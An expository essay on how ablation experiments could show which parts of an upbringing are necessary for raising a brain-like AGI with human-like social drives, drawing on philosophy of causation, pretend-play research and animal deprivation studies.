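# Ablation experiments for finding which parts of a developmental environment are necessary

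## What the experiments are meant to find out

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one part of a system and compare the result with that of the intact system. In research on upbringing, they remove part of the surroundings of a young animal, a child or an artificial learner, such as its playmates or a caregiver who stays the same from week to week. The developmental environment is everything a learner experiences while its lasting motives and social skills are forming. A component is any part of that environment that a researcher can remove or vary separately.

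The method has recently become useful in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI from doing harm. Some researchers propose giving an AI human-like social drives and then raising it, in the hope that it will come to care about people roughly as people come to care about one another. Nobody knows which parts of a human childhood the AI's upbringing would have to include.

### A learner with a built-in reward function

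Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across the full range of mental tasks. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form that learns within its own lifetime from experience and a fixed reward function, as the human brain probably does. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has worked for years on making such a system safe. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he describes the brain as running a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet.

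In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes an action in some situation and receives a number called the reward. The action changes the situation, and the cycle repeats. Over many cycles, the agent learns to choose actions that bring more reward in the long run, usually measured by the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan.

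The reward function is the rule that turns situations into rewards. Programmers write it, and without it the learning has no direction. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and video games. If its reward function always returned zero, MuZero would produce random outputs forever, and it would never start fighting for justice, however much more experience it had.

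Chance also affects how an agent turns out. Most agents start from random internal settings and choose some of their early actions at random, and a number called the seed fixes those random choices. Two runs with the same code and surroundings but different seeds can produce agents that behave differently. Researchers therefore train with several seeds and treat the runs as repeated experiments. If a single agent grows up without playmates and turns out unfriendly, the lack of playmates may not be the cause, since the same seed might have produced an unfriendly agent with playmates too.

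In Byrnes's theory, the human reward function is mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He calls these regions the steering subsystem, because their largely fixed rules decide what the rest of the brain learns to pursue. The cortex and several other regions form the learning subsystem, which starts with almost no useful knowledge. The steering subsystem's rules include the social instincts, the innate drives that make an animal or person care about others and about what others think of them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes identifies two of these drives as promising for AI. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think a friend is suffering. Approval Reward arises when the friend's feelings are about oneself, and it leads people to want their friends' good opinion and, later, to take pride in their own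 conduct. Byrnes would leave out the hostile counterparts, which make people enjoy an enemy's pain and pick fights.

A mistake in front of an admired colleague hurts, but no inborn circuit can contain the concept of a colleague, which is why upbringing matters. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes Byrnes's solution, in which circuits he calls thought assessors learn to use activity in the learning subsystem to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. A baby laughs at tickling, which combines a hint of danger with general safety. As the child grows, the assessor for laughter learns to respond to more and more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, eventually including jokes. If the social drives work the same way, they provide the motivation, and experience determines which people and which conduct they attach to.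 Some findings in neuroscience fit the theory, but its details are far from validated.

### Why a kind upbringing is not enough

Byrnes's proposal for AI follows from this picture, and he puts it as a formula that he himself calls somewhat oversimplified:

suitable innate social drives + suitable life experience → prosocial goals and values

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarises a plan in which researchers would first reverse-engineer the innate drives beneath human social and moral intuitions, then make some edits and install the result in an AGI.

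Byrnes argues against relying on the environment alone. A rock kept in a human household doesn't develop at all. People have also raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in human households, with affection and firm boundaries, and the stories often end with someone being maimed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument behind these cases earlier, in *Detached Lever Fallacy*. He compares people who hope to raise an AI like a child to a starship captain who pries a control lever off an enemy ship and expects it to work the same way on his own. He argues that kind treatment makes a child kind by triggering inherited machinery, so it would not have the same effect on an AI without that machinery. To show how complex such machinery is, he uses an example from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic complexity than one that always grows it, because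 it also needs sensors for cold and a connection from the sensors to the coat. An observer who sees only the cold and then the coat will attribute the coat to the cold alone.

The plus sign in the formula is slightly misleading, because the effect of an experience depends on the drives it acts on, so the two terms don't contribute separate amounts of goodness. Yudkowsky also explains that people overlook the drives because they notice what varies, and upbringing varies from child to child while the inherited machinery is nearly constant. For the same reason, people overlook anything that almost every childhood contains, and ablation is a way to vary it.

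Sometimes the learner supplies what its environment lacks. Yudkowsky gives the example of creole languages, which arise when children who grow up hearing a mixture of half-formed languages come to speak a language with a full grammar. A component of the environment can therefore look necessary even though a well-equipped learner can do without it.

Yudkowsky argues that a programmer able to write a conditional response to loving parents could more easily write unconditional niceness, without relying on parents. But Byrnes knows of no way to write such a complicated goal directly into a brain-like AGI, whereas in humans, drives and experience together do sometimes produce decent motives.

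Other researchers put more weight on education. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), argue that an AGI's behaviour in an unpredictable world will depend so much on its experience that no one can guarantee its safety from its design. They expect it to start out nearly ignorant and fairly harmless, and they think proper teaching at that stage is the best hope. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, likewise recommends learning from parents, grandparents and preschool teachers how to give machines human goals. These views conflict with Yudkowsky's point less sharply than they may seem to. *Safe Baby AGI* counts the initial design among the causes of behaviour and cites with interest a proposal for a built-in drive towards cooperation. It leaves open how much of that drive must be present before teaching can work.

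### The dispute over the loving family

David Jilk and three colleagues proposed in 2017 both installing human-like social drives in an AI and then raising it in a loving human family. They suggested that drives towards social interaction might be essential to the growth of intelligence, as well as making friendly behaviour more likely. In a later essay, *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, Jilk calls for an AGI “educated and reared much like a human child”, because parents and psychologists know far more about how children develop than anyone knows about how an alien kind of mind would. Since proof of safety is out of reach, he prefers a kind of mind whose dangers are more familiar.

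How much that experience applies to an AGI depends on how closely the AGI resembles a child. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warns that a design inspired by the brain may lack safeguards that an exact copy would keep. One of Jilk's co-authors has since abandoned the approach as inadequate, partly because social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer and because people behave well only within a society that holds them to it.

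Byrnes shares the worry about resemblance. A brain-like AGI would probably grow up without a human body, with an imperfect copy of the human drives, and perhaps with ten times as many simulated neurons as a skull could hold. If it resembled humans in every respect, designers could predict its behavior by looking at humans. Since it will not, he argues, they need to understand which features of the drives and of life experience have which effects, and why. He says nobody has written a book that explains this. Ablation experiments could help explain some of the effects of life experience.

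In a text last revised in January 2026, Byrnes says that raising an AGI in a family would probably work, but he doubts that it is necessary, practical or optimal. He also calls any opinion premature until someone has worked out the drives. He suspects that children learn mostly by watching people and less by interacting with them, citing the anthropologist David Lancy's finding that deliberate teaching is rare in most cultures. An AGI might therefore learn largely from video. Developers could label the people on screen as worthy of admiration or not, whereas parents cannot choose whom their teenagers admire. Byrnes thinks later experience in the real world may override much of childhood's effect, but he does not dismiss childhood.

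A good deal of time and money depends on who is right, as Byrnes's arithmetic makes clear. A computer chip switches about every half a nanosecond, while most operations in a neuron are accurate to perhaps five milliseconds, which makes the chip ten million times faster. Suppose programmers are 10,000 times worse than the brain at running its algorithms in parallel. A thousandfold speed-up is left, and twenty years of experience, about 7,300 days, then take about a week. (Byrnes warns that the true speed-up could be much lower, or higher.)

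An upbringing that requires live human company would take much longer, because people talk at human speed. A thousand hours of conversation take almost six weeks even without breaks, and Byrnes is thinking of thousands of hours. Three thousand would stretch a one-week upbringing to more than four months. Developers would probably have to repeat it many times before an AGI came out right, and meanwhile they would fall behind rivals who believed, correctly or not, that live company was unnecessary. As a partial remedy, Byrnes suggests that ten copies of the AGI could talk with ten people at once and then pool what they had learned, which might teach almost as much as ten conversations in a row.

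In his 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes is less hopeful about doing without live company. He now writes that watching video can give rise to Sympathy Reward but not to Approval Reward. This follows from how the two are defined, since a person in a recording can be happy or sad but is not thinking about the viewer. He therefore tentatively proposes adding live people who give the AGI problems and react to its answers, which is still far from a family. An experiment could test the prediction that follows from this: a learner that has both drives but no live contact should develop concern for other people's feelings but not for their approval.

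### Removing a part and looking at the result

Physiologists were the first to turn this into a method. In the 1820s Pierre Flourens removed parts of the brains of pigeons and other animals and recorded what each animal could no longer do. Birds without a cerebellum could no longer coordinate their movements. Geneticists later did something similar with knockout mice, disabling a single gene and looking for differences from ordinary mice. Machine-learning researchers adopted the word "ablation" for experiments in which they remove part of a system, such as a neural network layer or one source of training data, and measure how much worse the system performs.

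To ablate a component of a developmental environment, researchers have to leave it out while the learner grows up. Each ablation therefore requires new learners and a complete new upbringing. Researchers then compare groups of individuals, whereas a surgeon like Flourens could operate on an adult animal and compare it before and after.

Suppose that agents raised in a full environment help a stranger in 80 trials out of 100, agents raised without peers in 78, and agents raised without a stable caregiver in 30. A developer would then have some reason to leave out peers and a strong reason to keep the caregiver. These results would hold only for agents with the same reward function, though, because the effect of removing part of the environment may depend heavily on the agents' drives.

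Nobody can yet run this experiment on a brain-like AGI, because none exists. When pressed for a date, Byrnes says 5 to 25 years, or possibly sooner or later. The experiment may also never matter. Asterisk acknowledges that if language models, which work on different principles, turn out to be sufficient for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Bieger and colleagues call every safety proposal weak conjecture until there are running AGI systems to study.

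Until then the evidence has to come from other learners. Simulations allow the most control. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several artificial agents train by reward in a shared world, a researcher can delete one component, keep everything else fixed and repeat the run with as many random seeds as the budget allows. But the agents have only the drives they were programmed with, which are crude compared with a mammal's. In rearing experiments, scientists raise animals under altered conditions, for instance without a mother. These animals have real social instincts, though not human ones. *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies* combines the two approaches, drawing on controlled rearing of newborn animals and on AI models with simulated bodies.

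Only human children have the full set of human drives, and no decent researcher would take a caregiver away from a child to see what happens. Researchers can instead study natural experiments, in which some children lack what others have because of circumstances the researchers did not arrange. The best-known case is Romania's orphanages, where a child could lose family, conversation, play and adequate food all at once. This makes it hard to tell which loss did the damage.

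## Stating what "necessary" means before the experiment

The claim that a stable caregiver is necessary is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which outcome depends on the caregiver, which learners it covers, what else is in their environment, or how much care they need at what age. Researchers who settle these details only after seeing the data can defend the claim against almost any result. For example, if agents learn to cooperate without a caregiver, researchers can still say that a caregiver is necessary for learning to care about others.

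In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), J. L. Mackie calls the question "What causes influenza?" incomplete. The virus is a good answer if the question is about people in general, but not if it is about people living where the virus is already present, because the virus cannot explain why only some of them fall ill. Mackie calls the range of cases under comparison the causal field. Similarly, almost every child in an ordinary survey has had a caregiver, so the survey cannot show how much depends on having one. Mackie adds that someone asking about influenza in people can ignore a proposed cause's failure to produce it in rats. In the same way, a result from infant monkeys does not settle a claim about agents with a different reward function, though it may be a good reason to test the claim.

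For an upbringing, the field consists of the learner and the rest of the environment. The outcome matters as well, since on Byrnes's account live company is necessary for learning to care about people's approval but not about their feelings. Dose and timing matter because an hour of company a day might do as much as ten, and the same hour might do nothing after a certain age. A testable claim therefore has roughly this form:

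> If learners of kind L grow up in environment E without receiving component X in amount D during period P, at most a share s of them reach outcome Y by time T.

For a stable caregiver, with invented numbers, it might read:

> Agents with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward grow up in a simulated village with peers, speech and toys. Unless the same caregiver looks after them for at least four hours a day during the first three years, no more than 5% of them help strangers in at least 80 of 100 trials after twenty simulated years.

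Anyone can now see what would count against the claim. If the true share without such a caregiver is 12%, the claim is false.

### Four things people mean by "necessary"

In the strictest sense of "necessary", the share s is zero, so no learner of that kind reaches the outcome without X. Mackie's example is the yellow fever virus. Nobody gets yellow fever without it, but the virus alone is not enough, because some people are immune.

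Most causes are weaker than that. Mackie imagines experts who trace a house fire to a short circuit. They know that an overturned oil stove could have burned the house down too, so the short circuit was not strictly necessary. Nor was it sufficient, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. But together these conditions were enough, and without the short circuit the others would not have started a fire. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, meaning a needed part of one sufficient set, where other sets would also do. If R stands for the rest of the set and S for all the other sufficient sets, the outcome occurs exactly when this holds:

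(X and R) or S

A caregiver may be a cause of this sort. Perhaps agents become kind if they hear people talk about feelings and have either a stable caregiver or older siblings. In a village without siblings, removing the caregiver would stop agents from becoming kind, so the caregiver would look necessary. But a developer who added older siblings could leave the caregiver out.

Sometimes the substitute appears only because a component was removed. Mackie discusses a crime committed by Smith and Jones, whose boss would have sent others if they had not gone. Smith and Jones caused the crime, but it would have happened without them. Likewise, peers might spend more time with an agent that has no caregiver, and the agent might turn out well even though the caregiver is responsible for that outcome in the intact environment. Removing several components together can expose such substitutes.

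A claim that a component is necessary has to include a time T, because people also call a component necessary when it only speeds up learning. Suppose that after twenty simulated years, 90% of agents with live human company pass a test and only 30% of agents without it do, but that 90% of the agents without it would pass after forty. A researcher who stops at twenty years will report that live company is necessary. But twenty more simulated years may take the developer less time than the live conversation would, so the upbringing without live company could still finish first.

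Finally, a component may accompany the outcome without causing it. Children with many books at home may read well because their parents talk to them a lot, in which case giving other children books would do little to improve their reading. Researchers who remove such a component will find no effect unless they accidentally remove the real cause too.

### The example of pretend play

Psychologists have long had this kind of argument about pretend play, such as a child using a banana as a telephone. Many educators and paediatricians call it essential to development. *The Impact of Pretend Play on Children's Development* (Lillard, Lerner and colleagues, 2012) reviews the evidence for that view and two rival views, following a scheme by the psychologist Peter K. Smith.

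In the crucial model, which they associate with Lev Vygotsky, children need pretend play to develop well. Vygotsky thought that pretending teaches children to separate the meaning of a thing from the thing itself, and so leads to abstract thought. Smith favours equifinality, in which pretend play helps but is only one of several routes to the same result. Jean Piaget's view is closest to the third model, in which pretend play is a by-product, or epiphenomenon. He thought a child's pretending was mostly a sign that the child can now use symbols.

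Lillard and her colleagues illustrate how the models differ with the example of learning that other people have minds. Suppose children who pretend more are better at this. If pretending is crucial, the link should remain strong after researchers control for everything else in the children's lives. If pretending is one route among several, adults should be able to produce the same gain by talking with children about thoughts and feelings. If pretending is a by-product, this talk may explain the whole link, because adults who talk a lot about feelings also tend to encourage pretending. Training children to pretend would then help only when the training included the talk.

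Some of the experiments behind the claims for pretend play had this problem. Several training studies had found that pretending made preschoolers more creative, but the children in the play groups may also have had more attention from adults. In a 1983 study, James Christie tutored one group in play and another in skills, with equal adult contact, for twenty minutes a week over nine weeks. Both groups came up with more ideas afterwards, and the play group did no better than the skills group. The test was not perfect, because the play group did not pretend more in its free time. In other experiments, the tester knew which children had played and may have coaxed more answers out of them. When Smith and a colleague repeated one of these with a tester who didn't know, the difference disappeared.

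Lillard and colleagues reach different conclusions for different outcomes. For reasoning, the evidence supports equifinality and rules out the crucial model. For social skills and self-control, it leans against the crucial model but doesn't distinguish between the other two, and for language it fits all three. They admit that the crucial model is something of a straw man, since few researchers would defend it if pressed, though many have written as if it were true. If those researchers had had to write down a claim that named the outcome and the dose, they would have had to choose whether to commit to the crucial model.

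The dose also matters because a small amount of pretend play may be enough. In their reply *Running on Empty?*, Harris and Jalloul (2013) question whether weak correlations count against the importance of pretend play. They compare pretending to petrol, since a car runs as well on a little as on a full tank and stops only when the tank is empty. If pretending works the same way, then among children who all pretend at least a little, the amount will hardly matter, even if pretending is crucial. This seems right to me as a point of logic, and it favours ablation over surveys, because testing whether pretending is crucial requires a learner who does none at all.

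### Putting numbers on necessity

Researchers who assign X at random can say how often success depended on it. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), work with two quantities that Pearl defined in 1999. The probability of necessity is the chance that a learner that had X and succeeded would have failed without it. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a learner that lacked X and failed would have succeeded with it.

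Nobody can observe either quantity directly, because the same child cannot grow up twice. But random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so their success rates limit what the answers can be. Let p₁ be the success rate with X and p₀ the rate without it. If X never harms, meaning that no learner would succeed without X and fail with it, then:

probability of necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

probability of sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

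Suppose 90% of learners succeed with X and 30% without it. The probability of necessity is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and the probability of sufficiency is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86.

Sorting 100 learners into four types makes it easier to see where these numbers come from. In every column of the table, 90 learners would succeed with X and 30 would succeed without it, so an experiment could not distinguish the columns.

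| | X never harms | X harms as many as possible | Results with and without X are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 30 | 20 | 27 |
| Succeed only with X | 60 | 70 | 63 |
| Succeed only without X | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Fail either way | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Probability of necessity | 60/90 = 0.67 | 70/90 = 0.78 | 63/90 = 0.70 |
| Probability of sufficiency | 60/70 = 0.86 | 70/70 = 1 | 63/70 = 0.90 |

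If we don't assume that X never harms, necessity lies between 0.67 and 0.78 and sufficiency between 0.86 and 1. That assumption is doubtful when X is a caregiver, since an overprotective one might keep some agents from learning to get along with their peers.

*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) analyses a case in which the outcome stays random even after all its causes are fixed. The last column fits this case. If there are also no hidden causes, a learner's success with X carries no information about how it would have done without X, so its chance of failing without X is the general failure rate, 70%. This may be a reasonable way to think about training runs. A researcher can rerun an agent with the same seed and without X, but the agent meets different situations from then on, and the old random numbers soon apply to different choices,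 so the rerun may be no better a guide than a run with a new seed.

Thirty per cent of the learners succeeded without X, so X is not strictly necessary, even though its probability of necessity is 0.67. One success would have been enough to show this, provided that X was really absent and the success was real. Failures are much weaker evidence that X is necessary. If one learner in ten can succeed without X, a researcher who trains twenty learners without it will still see no successes about 12% of the time.

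The formulas also depend on random assignment, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, so the first formula gives only a 12.5% chance that the drug was necessary for a given user's death. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users. According to the trial, 28 of these 2,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. The 28 non-users who died make up that whole number, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the true probability is 100%. Children are not placed in orphanages at random either, so a formula that depends on random assignment can be just as wrong about them.

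### The quarrel over "necessary and sufficient"

The phrase "necessary and sufficient" appears in some 3,500 papers a year in genetics, cell biology and neuroscience, according to Nature's editorial *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018). The editorial discusses *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary* (Yoshihara and Yoshihara, 2018), which argues that biologists should stop using the phrase. A fruit fly needs the gene *eyeless* to develop a retina, for example, but the gene cannot build one without many other genes, so it is not sufficient in the logician's sense. The Yoshiharas argue that the phrase has done damage. Neuroscientists defined a command neuron as one that is necessary and sufficient to start a behaviour, and so few cells passed the test that some people came to doubt whether command neurons exist. The Yoshiharas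 would prefer "indispensable and inducing" or, better still, a full account of what each experiment can and cannot show.

Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that geneticists use the words as shorthand for two experiments. A gene is necessary for a process if disabling the gene stops the process, and sufficient if extra activity of the gene makes the process happen too much, or in an unusual place or at an unusual time. Calling a gene sufficient doesn't mean that it would work in isolation. In research on upbringing, the matching experiments are removing a component from a full environment and adding it to a poor one.

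Both sides agree that a part may still be important even if removing it has no effect, because something else may have taken over its function. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the example of the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Several studies had concluded that animals can recall memories without it, and researchers who relied on those studies might never have discovered that activating it can be enough to bring a memory back.

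Anderson and Sternberg also use petrol to illustrate the difference between permissive and instructive causes. A car needs petrol to move, but a full tank makes it no faster than a half-full one, whereas pressing the accelerator harder speeds it up. Removing either stops the car, so distinguishing them requires an experiment that adds more. This matters to a developer because a modest amount of caregiving is enough if it works like petrol, but more of it will produce kinder agents if it works like the accelerator.

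In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* (2017), Alex Gomez-Marin argues that when neuroscientists switch off a circuit and a behaviour stops, they have learned how to block the behaviour under the conditions of their experiment, but have not explained it. The result usually holds only on average, and the animal might have found another way given more time. Grace Lindsay similarly points out in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited* that a slightly different experiment can reverse the conclusion about the same group of neurons.

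Most of this criticism does not apply to a claim that specifies its learner, environment, dose and time, because the claim is limited to those conditions. Gomez-Marin's point about explanation is harder to answer. The result of a removal would be enough for a developer who wanted to raise exactly the kind of agent that researchers had tested. But a brain-like AGI will differ from every learner tested so far, so the developer needs some idea of what the component was doing to judge whether the result carries over.

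### Telling a necessary component from a copied one

A plan to raise an AGI like a child will include some components only because human children have them. Human caregivers feed children, comfort them, answer them, and are usually the same few people from one day to the next. An AGI doesn't need feeding. It may need someone who answers, or someone familiar, and that someone may or may not have to be human. Researchers can separate these possibilities by removing the caregiver, by replacing the caregiver with a program, and by bringing the caregiver back after a period of absence:

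| Hypothesis | Caregiver removed | Replaced by a program that answers and stays the same | Caregiver restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner needs a human caregiver | Outcome lost | Outcome still lost | Outcome returns, unless it is too late |
| The learner needs what the caregiver does, and the human form is copied | Outcome lost | Outcome kept | Outcome returns, and a program would bring it back too |
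| The caregiver only speeds learning up | Outcome comes later | Outcome comes sooner if the program helps in the same way | Learning speeds up again |
| The whole component is copied | No change | No change | Nothing to restore |

If removing the caregiver changes nothing, the caregiver may be just a copied component, or it may serve a necessary function that something else in the environment can also serve. The researchers would have to remove the likely substitutes too before concluding that it is just a copy. If they replace the caregiver with a program and the agents turn out badly, the result is also ambiguous, because a better program might succeed. A single program that works well is enough to show that the caregiver need not be human.

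Restoring the missing caregiver, which biologists call rescue, helps to show that its absence caused the loss. If the outcome returns with the caregiver, a permanent fault in those agents is an unlikely explanation. If it does not return, the caregiver may still have been necessary at an earlier age. Researchers can test this by restoring the caregiver at different ages in different groups. A component that matters only early should bring the outcome back only in the groups that get it soonest, while restoring one that never mattered should make no difference at any age.

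## Dividing a childhood into components that can be removed

If researchers remove the caregiver from a simulated village, an agent growing up there also loses its food, most of the speech it would have heard, and the only individual it would have seen every day. If the agent turns out badly, any of these losses could be the reason. Researchers therefore need to divide the environment into smaller parts before removing any of them.

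Human childhood is the obvious starting point. Almost every child has one or two stable caregivers, physical contact, someone who responds promptly to crying, people it depends on for food, other children to play with, older people to watch, correction, language, and surroundings that gradually widen from a cot to a house to a street. An AGI might need the functions these serve for a child without needing their human form. The table lists what each component may do for a learner and a way to remove that function while changing little else.

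| In a human childhood | What it may do for the learner | How to remove only that |
|---|---|---|
| Stable caregiver | Lets the learner get to know one individual | A different individual gives the same care each day |
| Physical contact | Calms the learner and signals safety | The caregiver does everything else but never gives the calming signal |
| Prompt response | Shows the learner that its actions affect others | Responses come just as often, but at random times |
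| Dependence for food | Makes someone else's goodwill valuable | Food arrives automatically |
| Peers and play | Gives practice with partners of equal strength | Every companion is much older and stronger |
| Demonstrators | Show skills that the learner can copy | Others practise their skills out of sight |
| Correction | Tells the learner that a particular act was wrong | Nobody reacts to mistakes |
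| Language | Reveals thoughts and feelings that the learner cannot see | People talk, but never about thoughts or feelings |
| Gradually widening world | Keeps tasks and dangers within the learner's abilities | The whole world is open from the first day |

The functions in the middle column are guesses, and most of the candidates probably have several. The guesses are still useful because researchers can use them to work out what a replacement would have to do, and can sometimes skip an experiment. For example, a hug calms only a learner whose reward function responds to touch or something like it, so if the programmers left that out, researchers can probably take contact off the list.

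### Taking the caregiver apart

Caregivers do most of the things in the table, but others could do many of them. In the village, a dispenser could provide the food, a neighbour could do the talking, and older agents could demonstrate and correct. The stable caregiver component would then consist only of the same individual coming back repeatedly.

Researchers could remove this stability by having ten caregivers take turns, each working one day in ten, but this would also make the care less responsive. The agent would still get its four hours of care a day, with as much food and talk as before. However, a caregiver who comes every day gets to know the agent and learns, for example, which of its calls mean that it is frightened. Ten caregivers on rotation would know it less well and respond to it less well.

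A simulation can separate seeing a familiar caregiver from being known by one, using two arrangements that are impossible in a nursery. If ten caregivers share one memory, the agent sees a different face each day, but every caregiver knows it well. If a single caregiver loses its memory every night, the agent sees the same face each day, but the caregiver does not know it.

In animals, the parts of care can be hard to separate because they happen at the same time. *Working across species down on the farm*, a history of Howard Liddell's animal research, describes how touch, smell and feeding between a mother goat and her kid all happen within a single hour after birth. Taking the kid away for that hour removes all three. Harry Harlow, however, separated food from contact in infant monkeys by giving them artificial mothers.

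Some components are nested, so they can exist only inside another component. For example, a caregiver can be stable only if there is a caregiver. In a Google DeepMind study of agents that learn by following an expert, the expert is one component, and the expert's disappearance partway through is another, nested inside it. Removing the outer component also removes the inner one, so researchers who treat them as separate will count the same loss twice. Suppose agents raised by a stable caregiver help a stranger in 80 of 100 trials, those raised by rotating caregivers in 50, and those raised without a caregiver in 30. Removing the caregiver reduces helping by 50 trials, but 30 of those are due to the loss of stability, which leaves 20 for everything else the caregiver did.

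### Ducklings that need to hear themselves

A list based on human childhood will contain what people notice about it. Experiments on birds show how much this can leave out.

Soon after hatching, mallard ducklings follow their mother out of the nest, guided by her call. Even ducklings from eggs incubated in isolation prefer this call to those of other species. A list of the components of a duckling's early life would probably include the mother's voice, which embryos can hear through the shell. Reynolds (1977), in *Embryonic auditory experience and maternal call recognition*, tested whether hearing it early makes a difference, using Peking ducks, a domestic form of the mallard.

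For about five days, some eggs received recordings of a mallard mother, some received recordings of a jungle fowl mother, and the rest received none. All the embryos could hear themselves and their siblings. On the day before hatching, Reynolds played them a mother's call and counted how often they clapped their bills. Embryos that had heard no recordings went from about 30 claps a minute to 55 when they heard the mallard mother. Embryos that had already heard her went from 27 to 48, so the early exposure had not helped, although with only eight to eleven embryos in a group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Embryos that had heard the jungle fowl recordings responded clearly to neither call, so those recordings did harm.

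Ducklings' preference for their mother's call depended on a much less obvious component, hearing their own voices before hatching. Gilbert Gottlieb tested this after noticing that ducklings start calling in the egg. The review *Developmental and dynamic systems* reports that the preference disappeared when he prevented embryos from vocalising. If these silent ducklings had heard a chicken's call in the egg, they preferred the chicken. Reynolds also cites Gottlieb's finding that Peking ducklings which had heard neither themselves nor their siblings no longer responded selectively to their own species' call over a chicken's.

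Gottlieb (1982), in *Development of species identification in ducklings*, identified what mallard embryos had to hear to develop the normal preference for a mallard mother's call, which has about 3.7 notes a second. Ducklings developed the preference if they had heard the embryos' own contact call at 4 notes a second. Hearing it at 2.1 or 5.8 notes a second had no more effect than silence. The embryos also had to hear how the pitch changed. A researcher who had tried only the contact call at 2.1 notes a second would have concluded that hearing it made no difference.

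The time of the test could hide the effect too. Playing the call at 4 notes a second worked equally well before and after hatching, but only if the ducklings were tested 48 hours later. After 24 hours they behaved as if they had heard nothing. Gottlieb then played the call at a mixture of 2.1, 4 and 5.8 notes a second, as embryos hear it in normal development, and the ducklings showed the preference 24 hours after hatching. The delay had therefore come from the unnaturally regular recording. A simulated caregiver that always answers after exactly one second might also have odd effects because its timing is so regular.

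Sometimes a behavior depends on an experience that seems unrelated to it. In 1979 Josh Wallman covered the feet of newly hatched chicks so that they could not see their toes. These chicks were less ready than normal chicks to pick up and eat mealworms. Toes are small and move, a little like worms, so seeing them may prepare a chick to treat worms as food.

Human childhood probably has regularities like these. A child hears its own voice, has one body, cannot return to yesterday's state, and lives among people who think at about its own speed. Parenting books have no reason to mention these regularities, but an AGI could grow up without them.

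### The dispute over the deprivation experiment

Biologists have long argued about what to conclude when an animal develops normally without some experience. In a 2024 essay on the history of the argument, the psychologist Gregory Kohn starts with Douglas Spalding, who in the 1870s raised swallows in boxes too small for them to stretch their wings and found that they flew shortly after he released them. In the 1920s Leonard Carmichael kept salamander embryos motionless with a drug, and once the drug wore off they appeared to swim just like other salamanders.

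Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology, the evolutionary study of animal behaviour, drew on results like these. In what he called the deprivation experiment, researchers raise an animal without any chance to learn a behaviour, then put it in a situation that calls for that behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* gives the example of a songbird that never hears its own species. If the bird sang the usual song the following spring, early ethologists counted the song as innate.

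Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that an animal is always isolated from something in particular, never from its whole environment, so an isolation experiment shows only that the animal did not need the things it lacked. He cited Zing-Yang Kuo's theory that chicks peck because their heartbeat makes their heads bob inside the egg. In Gottlieb's later work with ducklings, an embryo alone in an incubator had no mother or siblings but still had its own voice. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, came to agree that such experiments can show only which part of the environment had no influence.

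In his 1965 reply, Lorenz conceded that no behaviour as a whole is innate, since all behaviour needs an environment in which to develop (Browne, *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*). But he argued that some of the information behind a behaviour can be innate. If a male stickleback attacks the first red-bellied rival it meets, and nothing in its life could have taught it about red bellies, the information must have come from natural selection. The experimenter therefore only has to withhold experiences that could have taught the animal that information.

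Browne supports Lorenz with a case from the biologist Ernst Mayr. In one stream system, male sticklebacks have been black for about 8,000 years, yet females given a choice picked a red-bellied male five times out of six. It is hard to think of anything in their own lives that could have taught them this preference.

The weak point in Lorenz's reply is that experimenters have to know which experiences could have taught the animal. Senchuk (1986), in *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors*, imagines a chick that learns to peck at red spots on the inside of its eggshell and, after hatching, pecks at red seeds. An experimenter who kept seeds away from the chick until the test would wrongly call the pecking innate. Removing the spots by chilling the egg might not settle the matter either, because the cold could disturb other processes. Senchuk admits that the example is far-fetched, but Wallman's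 chicks come close to it, because a chick that has never seen a worm still has toes it could learn from.

Lehrman's objection limits what researchers can conclude when removing a component does no harm. If agents do well without peers, that shows only that peers are unnecessary in a village that still has everything else, so researchers should report what they left in as well as what they removed. Following Lorenz's reply, they can start with the components that could supply the information a given outcome requires, but Senchuk's example is a good reason to test the others too.

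Lorenz also warned about the opposite result, in which the animal fails. The experimenter may have withheld not only information but also "building stones" that the body needs to develop, or the test may lack the stimulus that triggers the behaviour. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, note that the visual cortex of rodents does not mature normally in darkness, so a rat raised in the dark may fail to recognise a shape because it sees badly. Partly for this reason, researchers often use chicks, which they can test within hours of hatching. In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, chicks that had never seen anything could recognise objects by sight after only touching them, so they did not need earlier visual experience to do this.

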